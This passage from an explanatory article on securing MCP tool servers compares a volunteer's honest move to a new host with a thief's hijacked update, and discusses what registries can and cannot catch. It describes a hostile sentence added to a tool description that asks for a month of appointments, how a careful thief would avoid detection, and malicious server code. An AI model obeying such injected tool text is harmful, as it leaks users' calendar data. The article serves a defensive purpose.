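|---|---|---|
| Publication | The volunteer publishes 1.5 with the new address | The thief publishes 1.5 with an address the thief controls |
| Comparison by the registry | New host, same tool definitions | New host, and a new sentence in one tool's description |
| Action by the chat app | It keeps the old address and asks the administrator | It keeps the old address and asks the administrator |
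| Decision by the administrator | The volunteer has announced the move on the old server's website, so the administrator accepts | The new sentence asks for a month of appointments with every request, so the administrator refuses and reports it |
| Follow-up | The volunteer shuts down the old host once users have moved | The registry marks 1.5 as deleted, and chat apps disconnect it at companies that had accepted it |

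After the takeover, an incident report would also include instructions for those companies to replace their calendar credentials, because a thief who has already copied them could still use them after the server is disconnected.

A careful thief would leave the tool definitions alone, so the registry couldn't tell the thief's update from the volunteer's honest move to a new host. The registry could ask for confirmation from the old host, such as a file there that names the new address. The volunteer can add that file, but a thief who controls only the GitHub account can't. If the old hosting company has gone out of business, the registry could instead email the volunteer and hold the update for several days. This gives the real owner time to object but delays an honest move.

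### What these remedies miss

If the thief breaks into the volunteer's hosting account instead, the address, the version and the tool definitions can all stay the same. The thief can copy every appointment that passes through the server without triggering a comparison or a request for consent. Testing the tools' answers would not reveal the theft either, because the answers would still be correct.

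Comparing definitions would also have missed the fake Postmark server's attack, because it was in the code. Docker's reviews of code changes had a better chance of catching it. Abandoned servers, however, can become unsafe without any update to review.

Checking updates doesn't protect users from tools that are malicious from the start, as most of the MCP servers that Ox Security flagged seem to have been. A registry has to catch these tools in its first review or, if that fails, make sure a withdrawal notice reaches the people who have already installed them.
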